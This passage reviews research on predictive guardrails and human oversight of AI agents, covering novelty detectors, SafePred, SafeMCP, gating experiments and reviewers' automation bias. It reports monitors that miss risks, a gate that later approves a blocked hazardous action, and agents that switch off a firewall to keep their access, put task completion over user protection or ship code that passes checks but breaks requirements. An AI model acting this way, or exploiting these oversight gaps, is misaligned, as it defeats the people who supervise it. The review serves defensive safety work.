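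*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in image classifiers, using the example of a detector trained on baskets and then shown a cup. Methods that examine small patches match each one to part of a basket and don't model how the patches should fit together. Methods that summarise the whole image could in principle detect the wrong arrangement, but they tend to rely on a few prominent features.

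To address this, Liu and colleagues divide an object into parts and compute two scores, one for whether each part looks familiar and one for whether the parts fit together as they do in known examples. They report that the method reduced false positives by about 55% on a benchmark of bird species. That benchmark tests small differences in appearance, so the figure does not show how many new combinations the method catches. A further limitation is that shape can indicate whether a handle fits a cup, but not whether the contents of two drums would react with each other.

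There is less evidence for world models. Aadithiyan tested five copies of a small model on a simulated task of swinging up a pole on a cart. He scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random problem case above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance. Disagreement among the copies scored 0.966 at detecting unfamiliar inputs. It scored only 0.550 on cases where the observations had surprised the model about equally but the reconstruction error differed about ninefold.

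A detector can therefore identify unfamiliar inputs very well yet be almost useless for flagging bad predictions. The experiment did not test new combinations, and the contrast was clear on only one of three tasks. The model was also tiny by current standards, with about 12 million parameters.

*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) reports a somewhat more hopeful result for a video model that estimates its uncertainty for each part of the picture. The researchers compared its videos with 50 recorded trajectories of a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. Uncertainty rose under unseen lighting, where the videos also got worse. In another example, it was high where a soft toy deformed in physically impossible ways. But unusual lighting changes how the whole scene looks, so it is easier to detect than a new combination of two ordinary objects.

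No established figure seems to exist for how often detectors miss new combinations in world models, so developers have to measure the rate for their own detectors. They can remove some pairs of items from the training log, retrain the model and the detector, and count how many moves involving those pairs the detector flags. They should also report the share of familiar moves it flags, because a detector could catch every new pair by flagging every move. If it flags all of 30 randomly removed pairs, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least about 90% of such pairs.

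Unlike a test of the world model itself, this test doesn't require anyone to mix dangerous chemicals. The removed pairs can be harmless because the detector only has to flag them as new. The test is fair only if the detector flags new dangerous pairs at least as reliably as new harmless ones.

When the entities are known, an explicit list of pairs avoids much of the problem. Suppose the log contains 110 of the 190 item pairs, and the 3 dangerous pairs are among the 80 it leaves out. A gate that refers every unlogged pair will catch all 3 dangerous pairs but also refer 77 harmless ones. If a chemist confirms that only the six chemicals among the items can react with one another, the gate has to check at most 15 pairs.

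### When the evidence expires

A change in the model, the warehouse or the agent can make some of the evidence out of date. How much depends on the change:

| Change | What needs testing |
|---|---|
| New kind of item | 30 combinations, and 20 pairs with existing items |
| New zone | 100 combinations |
| New handling rule | 120 combinations |
| Amended handling rule | The tested combinations among the 120 that involve it |
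| Retrained model | All 480 tested combinations |
| New version of the agent | A fresh sample of the moves it proposes |

Recorded trials can be used to test a retrained model, but their outcomes may no longer be correct if a rule has changed since. For example, if customs officers relax the clearance rule, a model that perfectly reproduces last year's log will predict losses that would no longer occur.

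A new agent needs a check even if the world model and the warehouse stay the same. It may propose rare combinations more often, or find moves that look safe only because of an error in the model.

Retraining can also preserve old mistakes. Wang and colleagues include feedback and updates among the ways errors spread through a system, since a flawed decision affects the data the model learns from next. For instance, a move that the gate wrongly refuses never enters the new log, so retraining cannot correct the mistake.

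Some systems update themselves while they operate. Mao and colleagues, for example, fine-tune their safety evaluator on new images without human labels, and report that this keeps accuracy high when conditions change. For certification, however, each update counts as a new version of the evaluator. The operator could freeze the evaluator between validations, or validate the update procedure and limit how far it may change the evaluator.

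The operator also has to detect unannounced changes. EASA calls the resulting loss of accuracy "model drift" and expects developers to look for it in recorded data. Missed risks are too rare to be a good warning. At the 0.1% limit, 10,000 approved moves a year would include ten missed risks. If the rate doubled, the expected number in a month would rise from 0.8 to 1.7, an increase that is hard to distinguish from chance. Errors in the predicted duration of a move are a faster signal because every completed move provides one, but they won't reveal a change in the customs rules. An expiry date on the certificate covers some changes that neither signal would show.

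### Narrow and wide envelopes

In the warehouse, few moves fall outside the 480 tested combinations, so referring them all to the specialist adds little work. The operator might want stronger evidence for each combination, such as 299 clean trials, which would show with 95% confidence that the combination's rate of missed risk is below 1%. Suppose only the 60 busiest combinations met that standard and accounted for 7,000 of the 10,000 moves. The specialist would then receive 3,000 referrals a year, or 12 per working day.

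The extra 2,800 referrals would cost €84,000. If the pooled rate of 0.06% applies to those moves, then without referral they would include fewer than two missed risks a year, with an expected loss of about €7,000. On these figures, the narrower envelope is a poor use of the specialist's time. But the pooled rate is an average, and the wider envelope would not be justified if a few of the less common combinations were much worse than the rest. The operator could run more trials on whichever of these have the largest possible losses and leave the others at ten trials each.

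Referrals can also help widen the envelope, because each one that goes ahead provides a prediction and an outcome to compare. This is slow for rare moves. Even if the specialist approved all 150 moves a year, collecting an average of ten outcomes for each of the 90 pair-tested combinations would take six years. The operator could get the same amount of evidence from 900 deliberate tests, starting with the combinations the agent proposes most often.

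## Does screening by a world model make agents safer?

Within an operating envelope, an automatic gate can screen every action an agent proposes and refer only the exceptions to a specialist. In 2026, several research groups built such gates, called predictive guardrails, for software agents. The developers report large safety gains, but another team found smaller, less consistent gains when it compared using predictions as a gate, using them as advice, and not using them at all on the same tasks.

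### Blocking an action and revising the plan

Most guardrails judge an action by how it looks at the moment. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to get a Python project running and does so by changing the version of Python that the operating system uses. Other programs that need the old version then break, and the repair may require reinstalling the system.

SafePred's world model is a general language model with a long prompt. It receives a text description of the screen, the task, the agent's plan and recent steps, the proposed action, and a list of safety policies. It then writes three things:

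- the immediate change on the screen
- the long-term effect on the task, such as an obstacle that would be hard to undo
- the policies that the action would violate, with an explanation

A fixed rule turns the violations into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the system blocks the action and returns the explanation to the agent, which revises its plan and proposes another action. The world model describes the long-term effect without a rollout, because Chen and colleagues consider multi-step predictions of a changing screen unreliable.

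One of SafePred's policies requires every action to serve the task, so SafePred also blocks wasted steps, such as repeatedly clicking something that doesn't respond. Blocking these steps could raise task completion even if it predicted harm poorly.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with a GPT-4o agent on 100 computer tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark. The share of tasks without a policy violation rose from 87% to 99%, and the share completed rose from 22% to 35%. Both results include tasks in which an attacker tries to manipulate the agent, which is a separate problem.

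The 44 tasks that the researchers selected for long-term risk involve only the agent's own mistakes. With the guardrail, compliance rose from 41 of these tasks to all 44. The paper gives a completion rate of 35.0% for this group, but that figure matches the rate for all 100 tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 44 produces it. The paper's other figures imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with the guardrail and 10 without it.

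A general safety prompt with no prediction also achieved full compliance on the 44 tasks, but the agent completed only one of them. SafePred's advantage here was that it prevented violations without stopping the agent from doing the work. Without the long-term prediction, compliance fell back to 41 tasks. This is some evidence that the prediction mattered, though a difference of three tasks could be due to chance. The guardrail nearly doubled the average number of tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes) and tripled the average running time.

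### Taking away dangerous tools

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMCP*, intervene earlier, by changing which tools the agent can use. Their guardrail runs on a server that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. When the agent requests a tool call, a world model predicts the next state and gives it one of three labels:

- Safe: no available action could lead to a catastrophic failure.
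- Critical: nothing has gone wrong yet, but some available action could cause a failure.
- Unsafe: a failure has occurred or is now unavoidable.

The server blocks a call that would lead to an unsafe state. It lets the agent enter a critical state, but removes the tools that could then cause irreversible harm. For example, an agent with an administrator account might switch off a firewall to keep its access. If the server removes the tool that switches off the firewall, the agent can still open the ports it needs.

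The main test without an attacker was ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with risks such as vague or misunderstood instructions. Safety is the share of runs without an uncaught risk, and utility is the share that achieved what the user wanted.

| Agent | Safety, without → with SafeMCP | Utility, without → with SafeMCP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.42 → 0.99 | 0.25 → 0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 → 0.98 | 0.17 → 0.15 |
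| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 → 0.94 | 0.54 → 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 → 0.85 | 0.07 → 0.07 |

The safety gains are very large. Utility fell for three of the four agents, and the most capable one lost the most.

The first stage of training SafeMCP's world model taught it to predict next states and future unsafe steps. Without that stage, the safety score with the GPT-4o-mini agent was 0.80 instead of 0.98. Training on the environment helped, but about two-thirds of the safety gain over the unguarded agent remained without it.

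ToolEmu uses a language model, GPT-4o in these tests, to simulate what each tool returns instead of running real tools. The developers used tools from the same benchmark to make their training data, so the world model learned to predict a simulator, and the scores don't show how well it would predict real software. However, the test tasks were separate from the training tasks, and the guardrail also raised safety from 31.2% to 77.6% on a benchmark not used in training.

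Wang and colleagues also describe a case in which the filter failed to predict a risk. A search for a guest returned an ambiguous result, and the agent then tried to email sensitive access records to the wrong person. The second check blocked the message. It worked because the harm required another action after the search, but it would have been too late to prevent any harm caused by the search itself.

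Zhao and colleagues summarise two related systems that combine prediction and judgment in other ways. SeerGuard screens a phone agent's instructions and then its individual actions, using a description of the predicted next screen. JANUS, by Xiong and colleagues (2026), trains the forecaster and the safety judge together and rewards forecasts that lead to better judgments. This could make the forecasts more relevant to decisions. But a forecast can help an automatic judge without being accurate, so a supervisor who reads it would still need separate evidence of its accuracy.

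### Advice and gates on the same tasks

To separate the effect of prediction from the rest of a guardrail, Zhao and colleagues ran the same agents with no world model, with one they could consult, and with one that could block their actions. By default, the same language model served as both the agent and the world model.

One environment, HarnessAudit, has digital workflows with limits on which tools, data and recipients an agent may use. Its safety adherence score starts at 100 and drops with each breach of those limits, while its completion score gives partial credit for unfinished work. The other, IS-Bench, has simulated household tasks. Its strictest measure, confirmed safe success, is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task and passed the safety checks.

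These are the results on the digital workflows:

| Agent | Adherence: none / advice / gate | Completion: none / advice / gate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 / 73.40 / 85.10 | 83.63 / 84.42 / 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 / 70.12 / 72.20 | 88.07 / 88.21 / 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 / 62.54 / 74.50 | 85.69 / 84.22 / 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 / 75.12 / 78.29 | 89.81 / 83.31 / 85.15 |

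The gate raised adherence for all four models, so the results on these tasks favour gates more than the paper's title suggests. Completion fell for three models, most sharply for GLM-5.3-Flash. Advice lowered adherence for two of the four.

Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. The researchers ran Qwen3.5-27B without a world model three times, as the baseline for three different predictors, and its adherence ranged from 76.81 to 78.79, so a change of two or three points, such as Gemini's gain with the gate, is weak evidence. The evidence that advice harmed Qwen is stronger, because its adherence fell by 3.4 to 5.9 points with all three predictors.

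On the household tasks, the gate raised Gemini's confirmed safe success from 20.38% to 32.98%. The other three models scored 0.6 to 7.1 points lower with the gate than without it. These scores are noisy too. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the world model on these tasks, yet it scored 5.5 points lower in the advice setting than without prediction. Forecasts can't have caused that drop, so it was due either to chance or to merely having the tool. Of the changes seen with the gate, only Gemini's gain is clearly larger than that drop.

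The increase in token use is much less uncertain. With the gate, agents used about 6.3 times as many tokens per task as they did without prediction on the digital workflows, and about 3.2 times as many on the household tasks. Each check repeats much of the history and the policies, and each blocked action requires a revision and another check.

### Which risks the predictors missed

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven predictors on recorded runs, where the agent's later behaviour could not affect the score. Accuracy was often high while risk recall was low, because most recorded actions were harmless. Some less accurate predictors caught risks more consistently than more accurate ones.

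For several models, risk recall fell sharply after horizon 1, which is the proposed action itself, even where accuracy hardly changed. The decline was uneven, and on some household tasks recall recovered at later horizons. Qwen3.5-27B was tested up to horizon 6 on the digital workflows. Its recall was lower at every later horizon than at the first, whether it predicted the distant step directly or worked through the intermediate steps. Qwen-AgentWorld, which was trained specifically to predict agent environments, had comparatively stable recall when it predicted directly.

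A predictor can miss a later risk because it misjudges what an action will do or because it fails to guess which action the agent will take. The test gave the predictor only the current action, so the lower recall at later horizons combines both errors. A gate that checks every action can partly make up for this, since each later action is at horizon 1 when the agent proposes it. But it cannot help in a case like the Python upgrade, where the harmful action comes first and the damage appears later.

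Many models also had lower recall on household tasks when they had general safety guidance instead of the rules for the particular task. A warehouse model that lacks the customs rule would have the same problem, however well it predicts where a pallet will end up.

### When corrupted predictions still help

If a gate improves safety because its predictions are accurate, then corrupting the predictions should remove the improvement. Zhao and colleagues tried this on the digital workflows, and also replaced the prediction with the true result of running the action in a separate copy of the environment. For Qwen3.5-27B, the results included:

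| Setting | Adherence | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.81 | 83.63 |
| Normal gate | 85.10 | 82.41 |
| Explanation replaced by irrelevant text | 88.56 | 71.92 |
| Risk judgment reversed | 90.13 | 13.67 |
| True result of the action | 84.71 | 78.30 |

Adherence was higher when irrelevant text replaced the explanation than with the normal gate. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent does not faithfully use the content of predictions. But they left the yes-or-no risk judgment unchanged in this condition, and in three others that removed, garbled or padded the explanation, so the gate could still block actions based on a real prediction. The safety gain therefore didn't require a good explanation, but it may still have depended on the judgment. The explanation did matter for finding an acceptable alternative, since completion fell by more than ten points without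 it. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, however, most of these changes lowered adherence as well as completion.

Reversing the judgment is a stronger test, because the gate then blocks actions the model classifies as safe and admits those it classifies as risky. Adherence rose to 90.13, but the agent accomplished almost nothing. With Gemini, the reversed gate scored 100 for adherence and 4.70 for completion. An agent that does very little has few chances to break a rule, so a high adherence score alone does not show that the model predicts accurately.

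The normal gate's benefit can't come entirely from the agent doing less, because Qwen's adherence rose by 8.3 points while its completion fell by only 1.2. The gain could come from accurate judgments or from making the agent reconsider, whatever the reason for the block. The experiments don't separate these two explanations.

Comparing a world model with a gate that blocks moves at random separates the benefit of prediction from the benefit of blocking more moves. Suppose a warehouse agent proposes 1,000 moves, 20 of them harmful, and a gate blocks 300 at random. On average, it stops 6 harmful moves and 294 harmless ones. Harm falls by 30% without any prediction, because a random gate's risk recall, the share of harmful moves it blocks, equals the share of all moves it blocks. Only the reduction in harm beyond that of a random gate that blocks equally often should be credited to the world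 model. If the world model also blocks 300 moves but stops 18 of the 20 harmful ones, its risk recall is 90%. It stops 12 more harmful moves than the random gate does on average, so most of the benefit comes from prediction.

If inaccurate prediction were the main weakness, replacing the world model's predictions with the true results of actions should help. With this change, Gemini's adherence rose from 72.20 with the normal gate to 82.38, and its completion improved slightly. Adherence changed little for Qwen and GLM, and Qwen completed less. Better one-step predictions would therefore probably help some agents, but all three still broke rules when the feedback on each action came from actually running it.

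### Agents that ignore or misread a forecast

In the advice setting, agents consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of digital workflows. They changed their next action after about 90% of consultations, but the recorded rate of unsafe-to-safe corrections was only 0% to 20%.

Qian and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*. According to Zhao and colleagues, the study found that agents may rarely use a world-model tool or may misinterpret its predictions, and that forcing them to simulate first does not consistently improve results. Operators therefore cannot assume that adding a preview tool will help an agent.

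Some agents treated a low risk score as permission. In one workflow, an agent prepared a compliance report and consulted the world model because filing was irreversible. The model predicted no violations, and the agent filed the report unchanged. The evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule. The consultation had made the agent more confident without checking that rule.

A gate that blocks a dangerous action and returns good advice can still approve the same action later. In a household task, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and returned feedback recommending that the agent switch off the strip. The agent tried, but the strip could not be switched off in the simulator, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the world model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, and the gate allowed the action.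 The strip was still live and the hazard had not changed, so the lower estimate missed a real risk, and the run failed its safety check.

### Errors over long rollouts

Errors also build up when a guardrail predicts several steps ahead. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *R-WoM* with language models that predict what happens in websites and desktop programs. Given an action and two possible next states, the models picked the right state in 77% to 86% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. When they wrote a whole plan for a task, only 50% to 65% of the plans agreed with the software's documentation.

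The two scores are not directly comparable, because a plan fails if any important step is wrong. The plan test also had only 40 samples, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Still, a good score on single steps did not show that a longer prediction was usable.

Mei and colleagues then let agents choose actions by comparing rollouts of one to four steps. With an ordinary language model as the world model, task success stopped improving beyond two steps and then declined. When the system retrieved relevant tutorials for the world model, success kept improving up to about three steps. For an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the tutorials raised success on desktop tasks from 31% to 39%.

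These experiments measured task success, so they don't show how many harmful actions the longer rollouts would catch. The method should still help predict the effects of institutional rules, which are often written down. For example, a warehouse model could retrieve the customs manual before predicting whether a move will void a clearance. Retrieval wouldn't help if the manual were out of date, or when predicting a chemical reaction that no document mentions.

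### Why the results conflict

The agents in the developers' tests had more room to improve. Without a guardrail, GPT-4o had a safety score of only 0.42 on ToolEmu, and it is much older than the models Zhao and colleagues used. Newer agents may already anticipate many risks themselves. In one household run without a world model, the agent switched off an electric fan before cleaning it because it had identified the danger in its own reasoning.

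Training is another likely cause. SafeMCP's world model was trained on tools in the test benchmark, whereas Zhao and colleagues mostly used general language models without further training. But SafePred also used a general model for its main results, so training cannot be the whole explanation. Using a separate predictor does not seem to explain the rest. When Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a different model as its gate, adherence rose by only 2.7 to 3.7 points, less than when Qwen checked itself.

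The guardrails also respond to danger differently. SafeMCP removes risky tools before the agent chooses, so the agent spends less effort on proposals that the gate would reject. Its runs on ToolEmu took a total of 382 steps instead of 584, and the estimated cost fell from $2.42 to $1.50, although gating multiplied token use in the other study. Part of the saving may come from runs that ended early, since utility fell slightly. After blocking an action, SafePred revises the agent's plan for the whole task, while the gate that Zhao and colleagues describe only has the agent propose a new action. On SafePred's 44 long-term tasks, removing plan revision reduced the number of compliant tasks by three, as did removing long-term prediction.

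Finally, the scores measure different things. OS-Harm marks each task as compliant or not, ToolEmu counts runs with an uncaught risk, and HarnessAudit deducts points according to the number and weight of the breaches. A guardrail that prevents the worst breach in each run but leaves several minor ones could score well on one scale and poorly on another.

Testing the guardrails on the same current agents and tasks, alongside a random gate that blocks equally often, would settle much of the disagreement. Before relying on a gate, an operator can run a smaller test by replaying recorded proposals with known outcomes and comparing the gate's risk recall with the share of all proposals it blocks.

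## How do people judge an action when shown a predicted outcome?

When a gate refers an unusual action to a person, safety depends on that person's decision, which the predicted outcome can influence. If the supervisor of the invented warehouse reads "no harm predicted" next to the peroxide move, she may still look up the two chemicals, or she may rely on the forecast instead.

No published experiment on AI agents seems to have shown people predicted outcomes of varying accuracy and recorded which actions they approved. In the closest studies, people saw correct statements about what an agent had already done, flawed accounts of finished work, or plain permission prompts.

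### Appropriate reliance and automation bias

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes appropriate reliance as accepting an AI system's correct outputs and rejecting its incorrect ones. Measuring this for reviewers who approve agent actions requires counting both the harmful actions they approve and the harmless ones they refuse. The second count matters because a reviewer who refuses every action approves no harmful ones but also blocks every harmless one.

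Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes two related problems. With anchoring, people agree with a system's decision more readily if they see it before forming their own. With approval fatigue, people face so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Sending fewer requests should reduce fatigue but not anchoring. Hiding the prediction at first might reduce anchoring, but it gives the reviewer more work.

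If the warehouse model is nearly always right about ordinary moves, the supervisor should usually accept its forecasts of them, and doing so is not in itself a bias. It is a mistake to trust a forecast just as much when it involves a combination on which nobody has tested the model.

### Reviewers who saw correct consequences

Hossain and colleagues built an approval interface that states the combined consequence of an agent's past steps and its pending action, and tested it on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half of the requests would have broken a restriction the user had set at the start.

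| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around a consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

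When reviewers had more information, their approvals fell mainly for harmful requests. Between the first interface and the last, approvals of harmful requests fell by about 31 percentage points and approvals of harmless ones by about 6.

Most of the improvement came from the additional facts. The consequence statement added no facts to the log, and its own effect is uncertain. Reviewers approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the statement and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the statement reduced approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each interface.

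The study is small, with 20 people per interface, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. Half the requests in the study were harmful, a far higher share than real reviewers would see. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

The study's most important limitation for learned world models is that every consequence statement was correct. The statements came from recorded events, so reviewers never had to notice that a confidently worded statement was false. Hossain and colleagues warn that a wrong summary could cause the automation bias the interface is meant to prevent, and they call for a study that gives reviewers deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries. Their results support showing people consequences when the statements are correct, but don't measure how often a supervisor would catch a false forecast.

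### Reviewers who saw a flawed account

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues came closer to addressing that question in three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants supervised the agent while it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. The agent's final answer was wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. The most common error, in six attempts, was that the agent estimated the youth price because it could not find it. Only three of those six participants noticed.

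In the third study, participants judged finished answers, half of which were wrong. They saw either the agent's ordinary record or a new interface with a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick beside it, much as a world model might wrongly show an action as safe.

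Participants judged 72.9% of answers correctly with the ordinary record and 77.1% with the checklist, a difference of two decisions out of 48. The averages in the paper imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the gain came entirely from accepting more of the correct ones. Participants who missed an error were more confident with the checklist, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the ordinary record. That comparison is based on 11 missed errors per interface, and the interval around the effect barely excludes zero.

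Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the checklist, compared with 271 without it, although this difference could be due to chance. An operator who judged the interface by speed and user confidence would have preferred the checklist, even though participants caught no more errors with it.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower kind of false reassurance. They gave each of 36 people six short Python tasks and a coding agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but still passed the automatic checks. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

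Of the 71 usable cases with such a silent defect, participants left 43 unresolved. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. (Four of the 43 were cases in which the participant noticed the defect but failed to fix it.)

The participants did some checking beyond the required test in 65 of the 71 cases. Their targeted checks produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35 cases, and they misread it in five of those. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing it with a cancelled charge would show nothing wrong, but testing it with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the balance would not return to zero.

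A passed check resembles a world model's "safe" verdict in that it is correct about what it covers, but people also rely on it for what it doesn't cover. More skilled programmers made this mistake less often. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests choosing reviewers for their knowledge of the subject, such as a chemist for the peroxide move, rather than for their experience with agents.

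### How often people accept permission prompts

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. These prompts contain no predicted outcome, but they show how people behave when approving actions is routine.

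The share of harmful requests that people catch is a better measure of their care than their approval rate, because if 98% of requests are harmless, even a perfect reviewer would approve 98%. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

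Those figures probably understate how carefully people protect their own work, because the testers had nothing to lose in a test environment. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the decline within a session is what we would expect from approval fatigue, and Anthropic's commercial interest does not explain it.

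*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports similar findings from interviews with software practitioners. One participant described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely, and another sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions. Participants also judged the same permission differently depending on its scope, the task and the environment, which the prompt alone may not make clear.

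The warehouse agent proposes 10,000 moves a year, or about 40 per working day. If the supervisor had to sign off on each one, she would soon be judging them the way the testers did late in their sessions. If the gate approved moves inside the operating envelope and referred only the 200 outside it, she would review fewer than one a day.

### What a compositional gap does to a "safe" verdict

Suppose that 2% of proposed actions are harmful and that the world model raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless ones. Its risk recall is 90% inside the operating envelope and 50% outside it. (All these rates are invented.) For every 10,000 actions of each kind, the results are:

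| | Inside the envelope | Outside the envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful actions marked "safe" | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless actions marked "safe" | 9,310 | 9,310 |
| Harmful share of all "safe" verdicts | 0.21% | 1.06% |

The same message carries about five times the risk when the combination is new. With a harmful share $h$, risk recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the general formula is

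$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{"safe"}) = \frac{h(1-r)}{h(1-r) + (1-h)(1-f)}$$

If risk recall falls to the false-alarm rate, here 5%, the result is 2%. This is the same rate as without a model, so the verdict carries no information.

New combinations may also be more dangerous to begin with, because pairs that staff know to keep apart don't appear in the log. If 6% of the actions outside the envelope are harmful, 3.3% of the "safe" verdicts on those actions are wrong, about 15 times the rate inside the envelope.

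The supervisor is unlikely to learn this from experience. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 moves a year are outside the envelope and 2% of the moves in each group are harmful. The model then marks about 9,330 moves as "safe". Roughly 22 of these are harmful, and only about two of those 22 are new combinations. Even if she sees every outcome, she will observe an overall error rate of about 0.23% and may apply it to the peroxide move.

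A false "safe" can also make the supervisor less careful. Suppose she catches 60% of harmful actions without a forecast, so 80 out of 200 go ahead. Suppose also that with the world model, she refuses everything it flags. Outside the envelope, it flags 100 of the 200 and marks the other 100 as "safe". If that label lowers her catch rate on those 100 to 20%, 80 still go ahead. If it lowers her rate to 10%, 90 go ahead, which is worse than having no model.

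Inside the envelope, the same loss of attention does little damage. The model marks only 20 harmful actions as "safe", so at most 20 can go ahead even if the reviewer catches none. Automation bias is therefore most dangerous where the compositional gap is large. The missing experiment would measure how much a false "safe" lowers a reviewer's catch rate.

### Showing whether anyone tested the combination

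The simplest remedy is to change the message. For the peroxide move, it could read: "No harm predicted. Nobody has tested this model on peroxide next to paint thinner." The supervisor would then know which of the two error rates applies and what to look up.

The warning has to specify what was not checked. Dissanayake and colleagues told their participants that the checks were incomplete, and most silent defects still got through. A general notice that "predictions may be wrong" would probably do no better. The researchers suggest highlighting which requirements the checks did not cover, but they did not test this.

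Weak evidence suggests that showing people a predicted outcome could help them judge an action. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three summaries of an agent's work. Participants recognised 65% of wrong answers with a summary that listed requirements and assumptions, and 39% with a flowchart of the agent's steps. Many participants who accepted wrong answers said the process looked reasonable. One participant liked the list of requirements because it showed what the agent could not find. However, each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

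People will soon stop noticing a warning that appears on every action. In the warehouse, the warning would appear on 2% of moves, which is rare enough to stand out. The warning also depends on the system recognising that a move is outside the envelope, and a detector can miss new combinations of familiar things.

### An explicit "unknown"

A stronger remedy is to show "unknown" instead of "safe" outside the envelope. The system should still show predictions of harm. With the invented rates, the model flags 590 of 10,000 actions outside the envelope, and 100 of those (17%) are harmful, compared with 2% of all actions. A prediction of harm is therefore still a good reason to stop, even where a "safe" verdict deserves little trust.

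If the supervisor were as careful when shown "unknown" as she is without a forecast, she would catch 60 of the 100 harmful actions that the model fails to flag. The other 40 would go ahead, half as many as when the model wrongly labels them "safe". This is the best case, since a supervisor who sees "unknown" too often may start approving those actions by habit.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor whose rate of "unknown" verdicts varied with how complete its records were. With complete records, it returned "unknown" for 6 of 120 violations and 2 of 120 harmless actions. With incomplete records, automatically blocking every "unknown" reduced the completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%. The researchers suggest sending these cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. They have not tested how people respond, because their approval interface never displayed a verdict.

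### Independent checks

A second check helps most when it fails on different cases from the first. If two checks each miss half of the harmful actions, together they miss a quarter if their errors are independent, but still half if they miss the same actions.

Anthropic's experiment allows a rough test of whether people and an automatic check make independent errors. The automatic check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Testers refused only 6 of those 116 (5%), compared with about 15% of the commands the check blocked. The commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people too, so multiplying the two miss rates would have made the combination look safer than it was.

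People and agents sometimes have different weaknesses. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested both on websites designed to manipulate users, for instance with options that are already ticked. People fell for the manipulation because they relied on habit and mental shortcuts, and agents because they put finishing the task ahead of protecting the user. Human supervision helped agents avoid more of the manipulation, but it narrowed the supervisors' attention and increased their mental workload.

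To keep its automatic check independent of the agent, Anthropic shows it the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a bad action. When the developers added the explanations and tool results, the check did worse on a test set of real actions that exceeded the user's permission. Without them, it still missed 17% of the 52 actions in that set, and the company advises against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

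A chemist who reviews the peroxide move should likewise judge it before seeing the forecast. Asking the world model to explain its prediction would not count as a second check, because the explanation would leave out the same reaction that the model does. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* made a similar mistake when they asked the agent that had written the code to check it.

### Asking for the reviewer's forecast first

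The supervisor could also write down what she expects to happen before she sees the model's prediction, so that the prediction can't anchor her estimate. This would plausibly help, but there seems to be no experiment on agent approvals that measures the benefit.

One weakness of the method is that a supervisor who knows nothing about chemistry will also predict that the peroxide will arrive safely in zone 4. When the model's forecast matches hers, she may be more confident than if she had seen the forecast alone, even though neither prediction accounts for a possible reaction.

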